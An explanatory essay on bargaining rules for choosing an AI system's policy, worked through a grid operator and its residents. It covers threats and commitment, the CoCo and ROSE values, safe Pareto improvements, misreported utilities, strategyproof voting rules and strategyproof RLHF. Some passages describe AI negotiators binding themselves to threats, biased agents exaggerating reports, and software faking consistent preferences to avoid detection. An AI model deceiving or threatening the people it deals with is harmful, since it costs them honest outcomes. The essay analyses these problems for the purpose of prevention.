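Suppose the region's grid already runs without the AI system and will keep running if talks fail. That outcome is worth 20 to the operator and 45 to the residents, so the disagreement point is (20, 45). The Nash solution is a lottery that picks C 35 per cent of the time and B otherwise, worth 62.5 to the operator and 70.5 to the residents. Now suppose that before the talks, the operator signs a contract that obliges it to cut off the residents' supply if the talks fail. Because the operator would also lose revenue, the disagreement point becomes (10, 0). The Nash solution is now B, worth (80, 60). The operator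 gains 17.5 points from the threat, though it would lose 10 if it had to carry it out.

The threat works because it hurts the residents much more than the operator. Between B and C, the residents gain 0.6 of a point for each point the operator gives up. On that stretch, a change in the fallback shifts the Nash solution in the operator's favor whenever the residents lose more than 0.6 of a point for each point the operator loses, and cutting the supply makes them lose 4.5.

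The operator is betting that it will never have to carry out the threat. If the talks were sure to succeed without the threat, making it would still benefit the operator as long as it brought less than a 25 per cent chance of breakdown. At exactly 25 per cent, the operator expects 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5, the same as without the threat.

### Nash's threat game

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his 1950 theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to a threat, then learns the other's threat and names a demand. If some feasible outcome meets both demands, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The demand stage leads to the Nash solution, with the result of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point, so each party chooses its threat by considering how it would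 affect that solution.

Suppose the residents can threaten to withhold money they owe for past supply. This would cost the operator 40 and cost the residents 3 in penalties. The first pair in each cell is the disagreement point, and the second is the Nash solution.

| If talks fail | Residents pay | Residents withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps supplying | (20, 45) → (62.5, 70.5) | (−20, 42) → (45, 81) |
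| Operator cuts supply | (10, 0) → (80, 60) | (−30, −3) → (77.5, 61.5) |

The operator and the residents each get a better agreement by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and settle on (77.5, 61.5). That agreement is still efficient, and if it holds, nobody loses power or goes unpaid. But a breakdown would now leave the operator 50 points and the residents 48 points worse off than a breakdown without threats.

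Nash assumed that something forces the parties to carry out their threats. Without that, the operator's threat to cut the supply is not credible, because once talks have failed it gets 20 by continuing to supply and only 10 by cutting the supply. A threat is credible if the party would want to carry it out when the time came, or if the party has given up the freedom to choose. The operator could commit itself through a contract that penalizes it by more than 10 for continuing to supply, or through equipment that cuts the supply automatically. Reputation can also make a threat credible, because a company that expects many such disputes may accept a loss in one to win the next. AI negotiators could make commitment easier if other parties could inspect their code and see that the commitment was real.

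### The CoCo value

The CoCo value, short for "cooperation/competition", does something similar for any game in which the parties can pay each other. Ehud Kalai and Adam Kalai developed it. The method splits each pair of payoffs into a cooperative part, half the sum, and a competitive part, half the difference. If the grid's numbers are thousands of pounds, policy B's payoffs of 80 for the operator and 60 for the residents become 70 for each side, plus 10 for the operator and minus 10 for the residents.

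In the cooperative part, both sides want the largest total, so they choose B and count half of it, 70, each. In the competitive part, each side tries only to get as far ahead of the other as it can. If talks fail, the operator finishes 25 behind the residents when nobody threatens, 10 ahead when only the operator does, 62 behind when only the residents do, and 27 behind when both do. Each side again does better by threatening, so both threaten and the operator ends up 27 behind. Half of that gap, 13.5, is subtracted from the operator's 70 and added to the residents' 70, which gives CoCo values of 56.5 and 83.5. To reach these values, they run B and the operator pays the residents £23,500.

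Kalai and Kalai proved that only this rule has a certain set of attractive properties, including that the parties' combined payoff is as large as possible and that a party never loses by gaining an extra action. In the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that the rule rewards people for inventing nastier threats. If the operator found a free way to do £1,000 of damage to the residents, it could charge them £500 for not using it.

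Diffractor attributes the problem to the property that extra actions never hurt the party who has them, and uses the game of Chicken to argue for dropping it. Two drivers head towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve. If one driver's car happened to come without a steering wheel, that driver will go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. Adding a wheel makes that driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that they take turns swerving. The proof of the CoCo value relies on this never happening. It starts with a party that can take only its most damaging action, and infers that the party must do at least as well when it has other choices. Diffractor replies that people may reasonably make concessions to someone who cannot help being dangerous but not to someone who chose to be.

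### Rules that give threats less weight

Diffractor's first remedy is to use the fallback that the parties would choose if the talks had already failed and threats could gain them nothing. In the table, the operator does better by supplying power whether or not the residents pay, and the residents do better by paying whether or not they have power. The disagreement point therefore returns to (20, 45), and neither threat has any effect. If the parties can pay each other, they run B and split the surplus of 75 equally, which gives 57.5 to the operator and 82.5 to the residents.

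Most games are not this simple. For these, Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that may depend on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and that no party would gain by abandoning alone. Computers can find such plans quickly, but a game usually has many of them, and choosing one reopens the dispute. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a coalition could get by itself, since that depends on whether the other parties cooperate with one another. Diffractor presents both problems as unsolved.

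Two objections in the comments are more fundamental. First, a party that can choose in advance how it will behave in general may have good reason to become one that carries out its threats, so a fallback built on threats isn't necessarily unrealistic. Second, the rule gives parties a reason to change what they want before the talks. For example, an operator that came to prefer cutting off the residents would no longer be bluffing when it threatened to do so.

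Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. Suppose the operator alone chooses the policy and the residents can only offer it money. Without payment, the operator would run A and get 100. The residents can pay it £20,000 and a penny to run B, leaving it with just over 100 and themselves with just under 40. This is the ROSE value. The CoCo value is 110 and 30, because A gives the operator so much more than the residents. Now suppose the operator could also run E, a policy that damages the residents' wiring and is worth 60 to the operator and −100 to the residents. The ROSE value stays the same, but the CoCo value changes to 150 and −10, even though the operator has no wish to run E.

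Diffractor proved that, in cases like this one, only the ROSE value meets five conditions:

- Nobody gets less than it could secure alone.
- The outcome is efficient.
- Duplicate options make no difference.
- The operator never loses by gaining an option.
- Free buttons that destroy utility make no difference.

For the grid, the proof starts with an operator that has B, C and a button worth (100, 40). The operator can secure 100 by pressing the button, and the residents get at least 40 whatever it does. Those amounts add up to the largest total available, so the answer is (100, 40). Adding buttons that destroy utility doesn't change this. Neither does adding A, because A is the same as pressing the first button and destroying 20 of the residents' utility. Finally, the proof removes all the buttons. Losing options can't help the operator, so it gets at most 100, and it can still secure 100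 by running A. The residents get the remaining 40.

When both sides have actions of their own, the ROSE value is the average of two cases, one with each side going first. The side that goes first picks an action, expects the other to reply selfishly, and pays it just enough to choose the reply with the largest total payoff instead. The other side then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first side what it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. A weapon that hurts the residents equally whatever they do lowers the total payoff and the residents' payoff from their best selfish reply by the same amount, so the operator can't use it to extract more.

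For larger groups, Diffractor first tried the Shapley value, which pays each member its average contribution to the coalitions it might join. This fails in one example, where a household includes a bomb that will explode unless somebody gives it a dollar. No coalition wants the bomb as a member, so the formula pays it too little and the house blows up. The final version averages over every order in which the parties could move, and it gives everyone at least what they could secure alone.

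If the parties can't pay each other, the ROSE value can give several answers. A point on the frontier qualifies if it is the midpoint of a straight line that touches the frontier there. One end of the line is where the first party gets the most it could ask for without pushing the second below its fallback, and the other end is where the second party gets the most it could ask for without doing the same to the first. With the operator's threat in place, those limits are 100 for the operator and 90 for the residents, and the points (65, 69), (80, 60) and (82.5, 55) qualify. Diffractor suggests a further round of bargaining among such points, but calls this an imperfect answer.

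The fallback affects the result only through those limits. If the threat would leave the residents at −1,000 instead of 0, the same three points qualify, whereas the Nash solution moves to A. The operator still gains at least 6 points from its threat. Without it, the residents can refuse anything below 45, so the operator can't ask for more than 87.5, and only (58.75, 72.75) qualifies.

Diffractor also found that the ROSE value remains open to conditional threats. The operator could still benefit from installing a device that spoils every reply the residents might make except the one it wants, though the reward would depend on what the operator gets out of it and no longer on how much damage it could do. Diffractor didn't know whether a better rule exists, and had no proof that the general version always gives an answer when the parties can't pay each other. The rule can also hurt honest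 suppliers. One reader described a baker whose loaf will be thrown away if nobody buys it. The rule gives the baker one cent, so bakers would have to agree on a price before baking. The neighbouring region in policy B would have the same problem if its power would otherwise go to waste.

### Making breakdowns less harmful

Other researchers accept that threats may influence the agreement and try to limit the damage when talks fail. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

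One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose the residents have an AI negotiate for them and design it to care as much about something harmless, such as the operator switching off a lamp in an empty room, as it does about the power supply. They also make the lamp slightly easier for the operator to threaten. The operator then threatens the lamp instead, and the AI concedes exactly as much as it would have to save the supply. The agreement is still B, but if talks fail, the residents lose the lamp instead of their heating. They don't recover the 10.5 points they lost because of the original threat.

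Another approach is simulated conflict, in which the parties agree to accept the result of a fight without having it. If the operator and the residents' cooperative were equally likely to win their race, and the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in collapse, racing would be worth 52 to the operator and 44 to the residents. Tossing a coin between A and C instead would be worth 65 to the operator and 55 to the residents.

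Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build such improvements out of "token games", in which the players choose symbols after committing to what each combination of symbols will lead to. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, and one player also has an option to concede that it would never normally use. By using that option in some cases and paying each other, the players can create a token game that moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash gives each player −2. Because the token game has the same strategic structure as the original, they assume that people will play it in the same way, and so end up better off whatever they would have done. They find that letting players pay each other makes such improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider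 a contract that depends on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

The parties still have to want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. The programs make their usual demands. If the demands clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient point from the overlap. Suppose the operator's program demands A and the residents' program demands C. Without renegotiation, the parties would end up at (10, 0).

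DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off using a program that guarantees everyone at least their worst payoff on the Pareto frontier. In the grid, those payoffs are 30 for the operator, from C, and 20 for the residents, from A. The operator can safely offer the residents 20 after a clash because they could already have had 20 by giving in completely, so the offer gives them no new reason to hold out. A more generous offer might. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that nobody can guarantee more than this floor in general, since players with some beliefs would refuse to go further.

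The floor of (30, 20) is much worse than any sensible agreement, so it matters most when a breakdown would be catastrophic. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both countries would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the result rules out annihilation.

The proof assumes that players submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code perfectly. It also assumes that each player is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that each chooses the more accommodating program when two seem equally good. People and companies can't show each other their source code, so the result would apply to the grid only if both sides handed the talks to software that the other could inspect.

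The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, set out in a 2026 agenda which of these assumptions it wants to relax. It also reports that the 2024 algorithm offers the floor even to a counterpart that has raised its demands, so a counterpart can bargain harder at little risk. The obvious fix is to make the offer conditional, but the organisation hasn't yet formally confirmed that this works.

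The wider problem is that, as with insurance, people may take more risks once a breakdown does less harm. The agenda therefore considers requiring each party to make the demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. A stricter version would require the demands that the party would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would refuse. The researchers haven't settled whether the stricter version is necessary. Another open question, raised by Oesterheld, is why parties should choose an improved version of their usual strategies over an entirely different strategy.

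Much of the agenda is about timing. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either learns what the other has done, leaving neither able to back down. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid a system to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war that leaves no humans to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would block safe Pareto improvements, and to write a pitch urging AI companies to keep the option open where that is easy.

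*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone commits at the same time. Two AI agents first make commitments gradually, and each can choose whether to learn the other's commitments. They then exchange demands and declare what they will do if the demands are incompatible. An agent might choose not to learn the other's commitments so that the other has nothing to gain by committing early, but this is risky because the other can do the same. The model still assumes that commitments are perfectly credible and that the agents have no private information, and it leaves out the choices of the agents' human developers.

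### What a designer can do

The simplest defence is to fix the disagreement point before anyone has a reason to change it. If the designers record (20, 45) before announcing that a bargaining rule will choose the policy, the operator's contract to cut the supply has no effect on the solver. This fails if the parties anticipate the rule. If the operator lets the residents' power station run down years before the talks, the designers will record its decay as an ordinary fact. Fixing the fallback also won't stop a party from committing to a demand. If the operator binds itself to reject any policy worth less than 80 to it, the solver will still recommend (62.5, 70.5), and the operator will be unable to accept.

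Designers who can't fix the fallback in advance can have the solver ignore changes that a party makes after talks begin. A storm that brings down a power line should still count, so they need a test for what to ignore. Diffractor's first remedy suggests asking whether the party would want to carry out the action if talks had already failed. Cutting the supply fails this test, since it gives the operator 10 instead of 20. But the operator could sign a contract that fines it 15 each time it keeps supplying after talks fail. Supplying would then be worth only 5, so the threat would pass. Reviewers would have to work out why the operator signed the contract, and the operator will have an innocent explanation ready.

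Ignoring a threat in the calculation also doesn't prevent the operator from carrying it out, so the residents may still have to choose between accepting B and losing their power. For such cases, Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that whoever makes it doesn't gain from it. If the residents accept B slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, the operator expects slightly less than the 62.5 it would have had without the threat. The residents expect about 45, instead of the 60 they would get by always accepting. The policy therefore makes sense only if it deters the threat, which requires the operator to believe that the residents will stick to it.

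The third option is to forbid particular threats by law or contract, or through limits on what the AI system itself can do. A ban has to cover both sides. If the designers forbid only the residents' threat to withhold payment, the agreement is (80, 60). If they forbid only the operator's threat to cut the supply, it is (45, 81). Cutting off homes in winter is more shocking than withholding payment, so it is more likely to be banned alone, which would leave the operator 32.5 points worse off than if both sides could threaten. Any list of forbidden acts will also have gaps, and a party that can't cut the supply may delay repairs instead. A ban on every binding commitment would close more of those gaps, but it would also stop the parties from committing to surrogate goals and simulated conflicts.

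## Finding and discouraging misreported preferences

A bargaining solver relies on the preferences stakeholders report, so a party can change the result without threatening anybody by misstating how much it likes each policy. Suppose the AI system stays off if talks fail, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), and each side submits either its true utilities or an exaggerated set. The operator's true values for policies A, B and C are 100, 80 and 30, but its exaggerated report gives 100, 50 and 0. The residents' true values are 20, 60 and 90, but their exaggerated report gives 0, 10 and 90. Both exaggerated reports keep the party's true ranking of the policies but understate the value of B, the compromise.

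This table shows the true utilities, the operator's first, when the solver applies the Nash rule to the reports.

| | Residents honest | Residents exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator honest | (80, 60) | (50, 70) |
| Operator exaggerates | (85, 50) | (65, 55) |

In the cell where only the operator exaggerates, the reported utilities are (100, 20) for A, (50, 60) for B and (0, 90) for C, with products of 2,000, 3,000 and 0. On these reports, a lottery that picks A with probability p and B otherwise gives the operator 50 + 50p and the residents 60 − 40p. The product is 3,000 + 1,000p − 2,000p², which peaks at 3,125 when p = 1/4. Mixing in C only lowers it. The solver therefore picks A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise. This lottery's true utilities are 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85 for the operator and 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50 for the residents.

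When the residents exaggerate, B looks so bad that some lotteries between A and C seem better for both sides, so the solver drops B. If both sides exaggerate, it picks A or C with equal probability.

Each side gains by exaggerating, whatever the other reports. The operator gains 5 points against honest residents and 15 against exaggerating ones, while the residents gain 10 against an honest operator and 5 against an exaggerating one. But if both exaggerate, the operator ends up 15 points below the honest result and the residents 5 below. The solver can't detect this loss, because the coin toss lies on the frontier of the reported utilities.

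Understating an option's value too much can also hurt the operator. If it reports B at 43 instead of 50, it gets about 87. If it reports B at 40, B falls below the line between A and C, so the solver replaces it with a lottery between those two. The operator then gets 75, less than it would have got by telling the truth.

Changing the rule doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the operator's lie raises its utility from 72 to 83.5. The residents' lie is too extreme for that rule and lowers their utility by about 4 points if the operator is honest, but a milder lie, rating B at 40, would raise it from 64.8 to about 70.

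### Why it pays to look bold

An operator that puts B at 50 claims to be indifferent between B and a gamble with equal chances of A and the fallback. It would actually refuse that gamble unless the chance of A were at least 80 per cent, so it is overstating its willingness to take risks.

Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules favour the bolder party, as the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, explain the Nash case with a condition on the proportion by which a party's utility rises when its share grows slightly. Of the two people dividing a pie, the bold one values a share at its size and the cautious one at the square root of its size. At an even split, another hundredth of the pie raises the bold person's utility by 2 per cent and the cautious person's by only 1 per cent, so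 the product of their utilities grows if the bold person gets more. The product is largest when these percentages are equal, which happens when the cautious person has a third of the pie.

The cautious person can escape this by claiming to value each share of the pie in proportion to its size. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this kind of lie. When everyone knows how the parties rank the options and only their attitudes to risk are private, the best report under the Nash rule is the least cautious one that fits the ranking, whatever the other side reports. With a single good to divide, every party does this and the result is an equal split. Lying here corrects an unfairness in the honest solution, and the whole pie is still divided.

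That result depends on these models requiring each reported utility to show diminishing or constant returns. If both people could report the square of their share, the solver would treat them as risk-seeking and toss a coin for the whole pie. The cautious person values half a pie at 0.71 but that coin toss at only 0.5. The grid's stakeholders face no such limit on their reports, which is why their lies destroy value.

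When the parties' rankings are also private, no report is best regardless of what the others do. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed two people dividing several goods, each of whom declares a utility function. In the equilibria where both declare linear utilities, the outcome is the one they would reach by buying the goods with equal budgets at market-clearing prices. These equilibria therefore depend on the parties' true preferences, even though neither has stated them.

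An AI policy is more like a public good than a pie, because everyone shares in the same amount. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends Sobel's result to public goods. The corresponding outcome is a Lindahl allocation, in which each party pays its own price per unit, the prices add up to the cost, and everybody wants the same quantity at those prices. Suppose the operator and the residents each have £50 million, and that whatever the price, the residents would spend 60 per cent of their money on reserves and the operator 20 per cent. They would then buy £40 million of reserves, with the residents paying 75p of each pound and the operator 25p.

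The result requires that every party prefer a mixture of money and the public good to any bundle that lacks one of them. Kıbrıs gives a two-party example without that condition in which the parties' lies can lead to an outcome that both could improve on. The result also requires that the parties be able to pay, and that they settle on the straight-line equilibria, since others can be inefficient. It is of little help for the grid, where nobody has agreed to any payments.

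A party can sometimes gain by appearing more risk-averse. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied bargains in which the agreement may be a lottery that could leave a party worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms it needs to agree.

Suppose the neighbours won't supply power, so only A and C are left, and the fallback is worth 50 to each side. The operator needs at least a 29 per cent chance of A to match the fallback, and the residents will accept at most 57 per cent. The Nash solution is halfway between, at 43 per cent, and is worth 60 to each side. If the operator claims that C is worth 10 to it instead of 30, its apparent minimum rises to 44 per cent and the solution to 51 per cent, which raises its true utility from 60 to 65.6. If it claimed that C was worth less than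 about −17, no lottery would seem acceptable to both sides, and it would get only its fallback of 50.

Rausser and Simon show that the usual rule, that more cautious bargainers get less, is fragile. For any bargainer, they find another who is more cautious about every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something almost as bad, and who still gets more against every opponent. In a bargaining model by the economist Martin Osborne, a person may also want to appear more cautious than they are. An auditor therefore can't assume that a cautious-looking report is honest. It is more useful to ask how much the party fears outcomes near the fallback.

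### The price of honesty

Designers could look for a strategyproof rule, under which no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the form such a rule must take. Each party in effect faces a menu that depends only on the others' reports, and the rule gives it the option it likes best. The Nash rule is not strategyproof in the grid, because when the residents report honestly, the operator gets 80 by reporting honestly but could get at least 87 by misreporting.

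Few voting rules are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by lying. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any voting rule that chooses among three or more options without using chance must be open to manipulation, always give one person their first choice, or only ever choose between two fixed options. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, then allowed lotteries and showed that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules in which either one voter has all the influence or only two options can win. He gives three examples. The first draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third tosses a coin to choose between those two methods. Nobody gains by lying under any of them, because a false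 ballot can only shift the result towards something the voter likes less.

Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that letting voters report utilities, rather than only rankings as Gibbard's voters do, doesn't allow a better rule. As Börgers and Smith (2011) state the result in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, if honesty must always be the best strategy and the rule must adopt any option that everybody ranks first, the rule must be a random dictatorship, with each person's chance of being picked fixed in advance.

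In the grid, a random dictatorship gives the parties (65, 55), exactly what they get when both lie to the Nash solver. A designer who adopts this truthful rule for the grid can therefore be sure that the reports are sincere, but doesn't recover what the parties lose by lying.

Börgers and Smith found a partial solution. They let each party's best strategy depend on its beliefs about the others, but design the rule without knowing those beliefs. Under some of these rules, every party expects to do at least as well as it would under a random dictatorship, and sometimes better.

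Suppose the parties name their favourites for a coin toss, but if both also tick a box, the solver runs B instead. The operator and the residents would both tick and get 80 and 60. A party that expects to lose by ticking can leave the box blank and keep the toss. But the operator may regret ticking if the residents' favourite turns out to be A as well, because the toss would have given it A for certain. Börgers and Smith prove that no rule beats random dictatorship when rules are judged by what the parties would want after learning each other's preferences.

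Payments can also discourage misreporting. In a scheme named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, the solver picks the policy with the largest reported total, and each party pays for the loss its presence causes the others. If the grid's numbers are in thousands of pounds, the solver picks B. Without the operator, the residents would have got C, worth 90 to them instead of 60, so the operator pays £30,000. Without the residents, the operator would have got 100 instead of 80, so the residents pay £20,000. If the operator exaggerated as before, the solver would pick A and charge it £70,000, leaving it with a net value of £30,000 instead of £50,000.

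Honest reporting is now the best strategy, but neither party can receive the £50,000, because returning it according to their reports would again give them a reason to misreport. The operator ends with 50 and the residents with 40, less than they would get from the coin toss, unless they value what the money pays for.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and either might value it more, no payment scheme can be truthful, voluntary and self-financing and also complete every worthwhile sale. Suppose the operator's cost of supplying backup power and the value of that power to the residents are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The best possible scheme completes the sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least £25, and loses about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

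### Learning from people who may lie

Similar problems arise in training AI systems on human feedback. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who compare pairs of a system's behaviours. Each behaviour has measurable features, which each labeller weights differently. The system estimates these weights from the comparisons, then trains a policy. Labellers may answer as if they had different weights to influence the resulting policy.

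The first counterexample concerns a method that maximizes the labellers' total reward. Behaviour *a* scores 0.5 on each of two features, and behaviour *b* scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeller 1 cares only about the first feature and labeller 2 only about the second. If both answer honestly, the total reward is 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*, so the policy does *a* and each labeller gets 0.5. If labeller 1 instead answers as if it hated the second feature, giving the first feature a weight of 1 and the second −1, the total for *a* drops to 0.5 while the total for *b* stays at 0.75. The policy then does *b*, so labeller 1 gets 0.75 and labeller 2 gets nothing.

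The second counterexample uses a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeller. Labeller 2 now gives each feature a weight of one half. Honest answers again lead to a, which gives both labellers 0.5, while b would leave labeller 2 with 0.375. If labeller 1 tells the same lie, they appear to get nothing from a, so the method chooses b to protect them, and their true reward is again 0.75.

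A single labeller who misreports its preferences can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose every labeller but one highly values behaviour A, and the last slightly prefers behaviour B, which also has a lot of a feature nobody cares about. The last labeller claims to care intensely about that feature. If its claimed weight exceeds the others' real weights, the system chooses B, and the others lose nearly everything while the liar gains almost nothing.

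Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite to show how much reward can be lost by preventing misreporting. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. For example, suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and about 0 to the others, and share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. A random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one labeller chosen at random, yields a total reward of about 1, while the second choice would yield nearly 10.

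Pessimistic Median of MLEs gets around the bound by restricting the problem to cases where the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting any other. The method estimates each labeller's weights, together with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best in the worst case within the margins. Because the features can be adjusted independently, only the sign of each median matters. If a labeller likes a feature and the median is already positive, exaggerating changes nothing. If the median is negative, exaggerating doesn't move it, because the labeller's weight is already above it.

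When the weights are known exactly, honesty is the best strategy. When they are estimated, errors can flip a sign, so a labeller may gain by lying, but the bound on that gain halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples. The bound also depends on the comparisons covering every kind of behaviour that a lie might bring about, whereas ordinary guarantees need them to cover only the best policy. The loss in average reward has two parts. One shrinks as more labellers join, because their median approaches their mean, and the other grows with the number of labellers unless each makes many more comparisons.

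This makes the method promising for thousands of labellers but unsuitable for the grid, where two parties are too few for a median to mean much and reserves can't rise without raising costs. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If two parties put a weight of 1 on importing power and a third puts −10, the median is 1, which favours importing even though the third party loses far more than the others gain.

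Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that preferences are known and ask which ways of combining them are safe. One safe way is to hold a separate vote on each question the system will face, such as whether to import power on a particular cold evening. The vote counts only which side each person takes, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. Standard training on pooled comparisons comes close to this when people answer consistently. The trained model then behaves, on average, as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and followed that person's answer.

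They also prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and the majority mildly wants the opposite. They then fitted preferences to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, the last with 2,387 participants. In all four datasets, a random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. Stakeholders who need a bargaining solver disagree about direction, so these results are weak evidence of how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose for them.

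### Choosing a negotiator that exaggerates

A party can also delegate its report to software and choose software with a bias in its favour. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game that comes before the negotiation. In their first example, two companies each choose an expensive or a cheap AI model to bargain over a contract, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the talks more efficient but gives its owner a larger share. Whatever the other does, each company does best with a cheap model, and the second also does best with the tool. Their payoffs are then 3.90 each, compared with 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used expensive models without the tool.

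Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company gets slightly less than before, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of bargaining between 13 language models, all now superseded. Without intervention, the two sides would choose different versions of Anthropic's Claude. When a platform allowed only Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, total utility rose by 11 per cent. Including the outdated version created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending a pair of models, with a discount only if both sides followed the recommendation, raised the total by 30 per cent. The discounts amounted to about a tenth of the original total.

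A bargaining solver can be misled by an agent that sincerely reports a biased estimate. The operator could pick interviewing software whose questions tend to produce low scores for compromises, and an inspector would find no false statements. The obvious protection is to have the same software interview every party. Any bias would then affect everyone, though some parties may suffer more than others.

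### Signs of a lie

Utilities are hard to check because no record contains them, but they imply choices, which records do contain. An operator that reports a utility of 50 for B is claiming that it would take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A rather than B for certain. If it turned down a similar gamble with a 70 per cent chance last year, either the report or that choice is misleading. By reporting that C is worth 0, the operator is also claiming that large reserves are as bad for it as having no AI system at all. Its accounts should show whether the cost of the reserves would really cancel the system's benefit.

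Past choices are imperfect evidence of preferences because circumstances change and people answer questions about gambles inconsistently. A company that expects its past choices to be checked may also arrange its record in advance. Asking the same question in several ways catches careless liars, but software can stay consistent by answering every question from the same invented table of preferences.

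Another sign of misreporting is a report that rates one policy near the top of the scale and every compromise near the bottom. Both lies in the grid example tend to look like this. So does the honest report of a family with a home ventilator, for whom a three-hour blackout may be almost as bad as a seven-hour one. Such a report is therefore a good reason to question a party, but a poor reason to punish it. The same applies when a party suddenly claims to care strongly about a by-product of its favourite policy, which is how the single liar in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues succeeds.

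### Checks that reduce the gain

Random audits can deter lies without checking every report. The penalty has to exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of being caught. The operator gains at most 15 points from its lie, so if one report in five is audited and audits always find the truth, its penalty must exceed 75 points. The residents' penalty must exceed 50. If audits miss half of all lies, these thresholds double to 150 and 100, and the operator's penalty is then more than its entire payoff from B. If one audit in twenty wrongly condemns an honest operator, that operator loses an average of 0.75 points per report to the 75-point penalty.

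Sealed reports are easier to implement. Each party publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, then reveals the report once every fingerprint is public, so no party can adjust its numbers after seeing the others'. This makes exaggerating riskier, because the operator needs to know the residents' numbers to judge that falsely reporting 43 would help it while reporting 40 would hurt it. Honesty still isn't the best strategy in the grid, where exaggerating is better against either report. The protection is also weak if the parties know each other well, as a grid company and its customers probably do.

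Coarse reports leave less room for exaggeration. If the solver accepts only rankings, the operator can't understate B's value without putting it below C, which is a much bigger lie. But the rankings in the grid would be the same if B were worth only 40 to each side, and then a coin toss between A and C would be better for both. Rankings therefore leave out the information that makes B the right choice. Separate votes on each question have a similar drawback, because the parties can no longer concede on questions they care little about in exchange for getting their way on those they care about a lot.

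Repeated bargaining helps keep the parties honest if they renew the policy every year and can tell when somebody has lied. Suppose each side stays honest until it sees a lie, then exaggerates every year after. By lying, the operator would gain 5 points once and lose 15 in every later year, so it stays honest if it values next year at least a quarter as much as this one. The residents would gain 10 once and lose 5 in every later year, so they stay honest only if they value next year at least two thirds as much as this one. If the policy is chosen once for the system's whole working life, neither side has this reason to stay honest.

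None of these checks applies to a party that enters the talks as several stakeholders. That problem concerns how weight is divided among stakeholders.

### Do formal desiderata help?

Formal desiderata make some lies harder. In the Open Agency Architecture, the shared model predicts what each policy does, so the residents can't falsely claim that policy B would leave them without power for days. They can misstate only how much they would mind the predicted effects. A formal statement also stays on record, so others can compare it with what the same party asked for last time.

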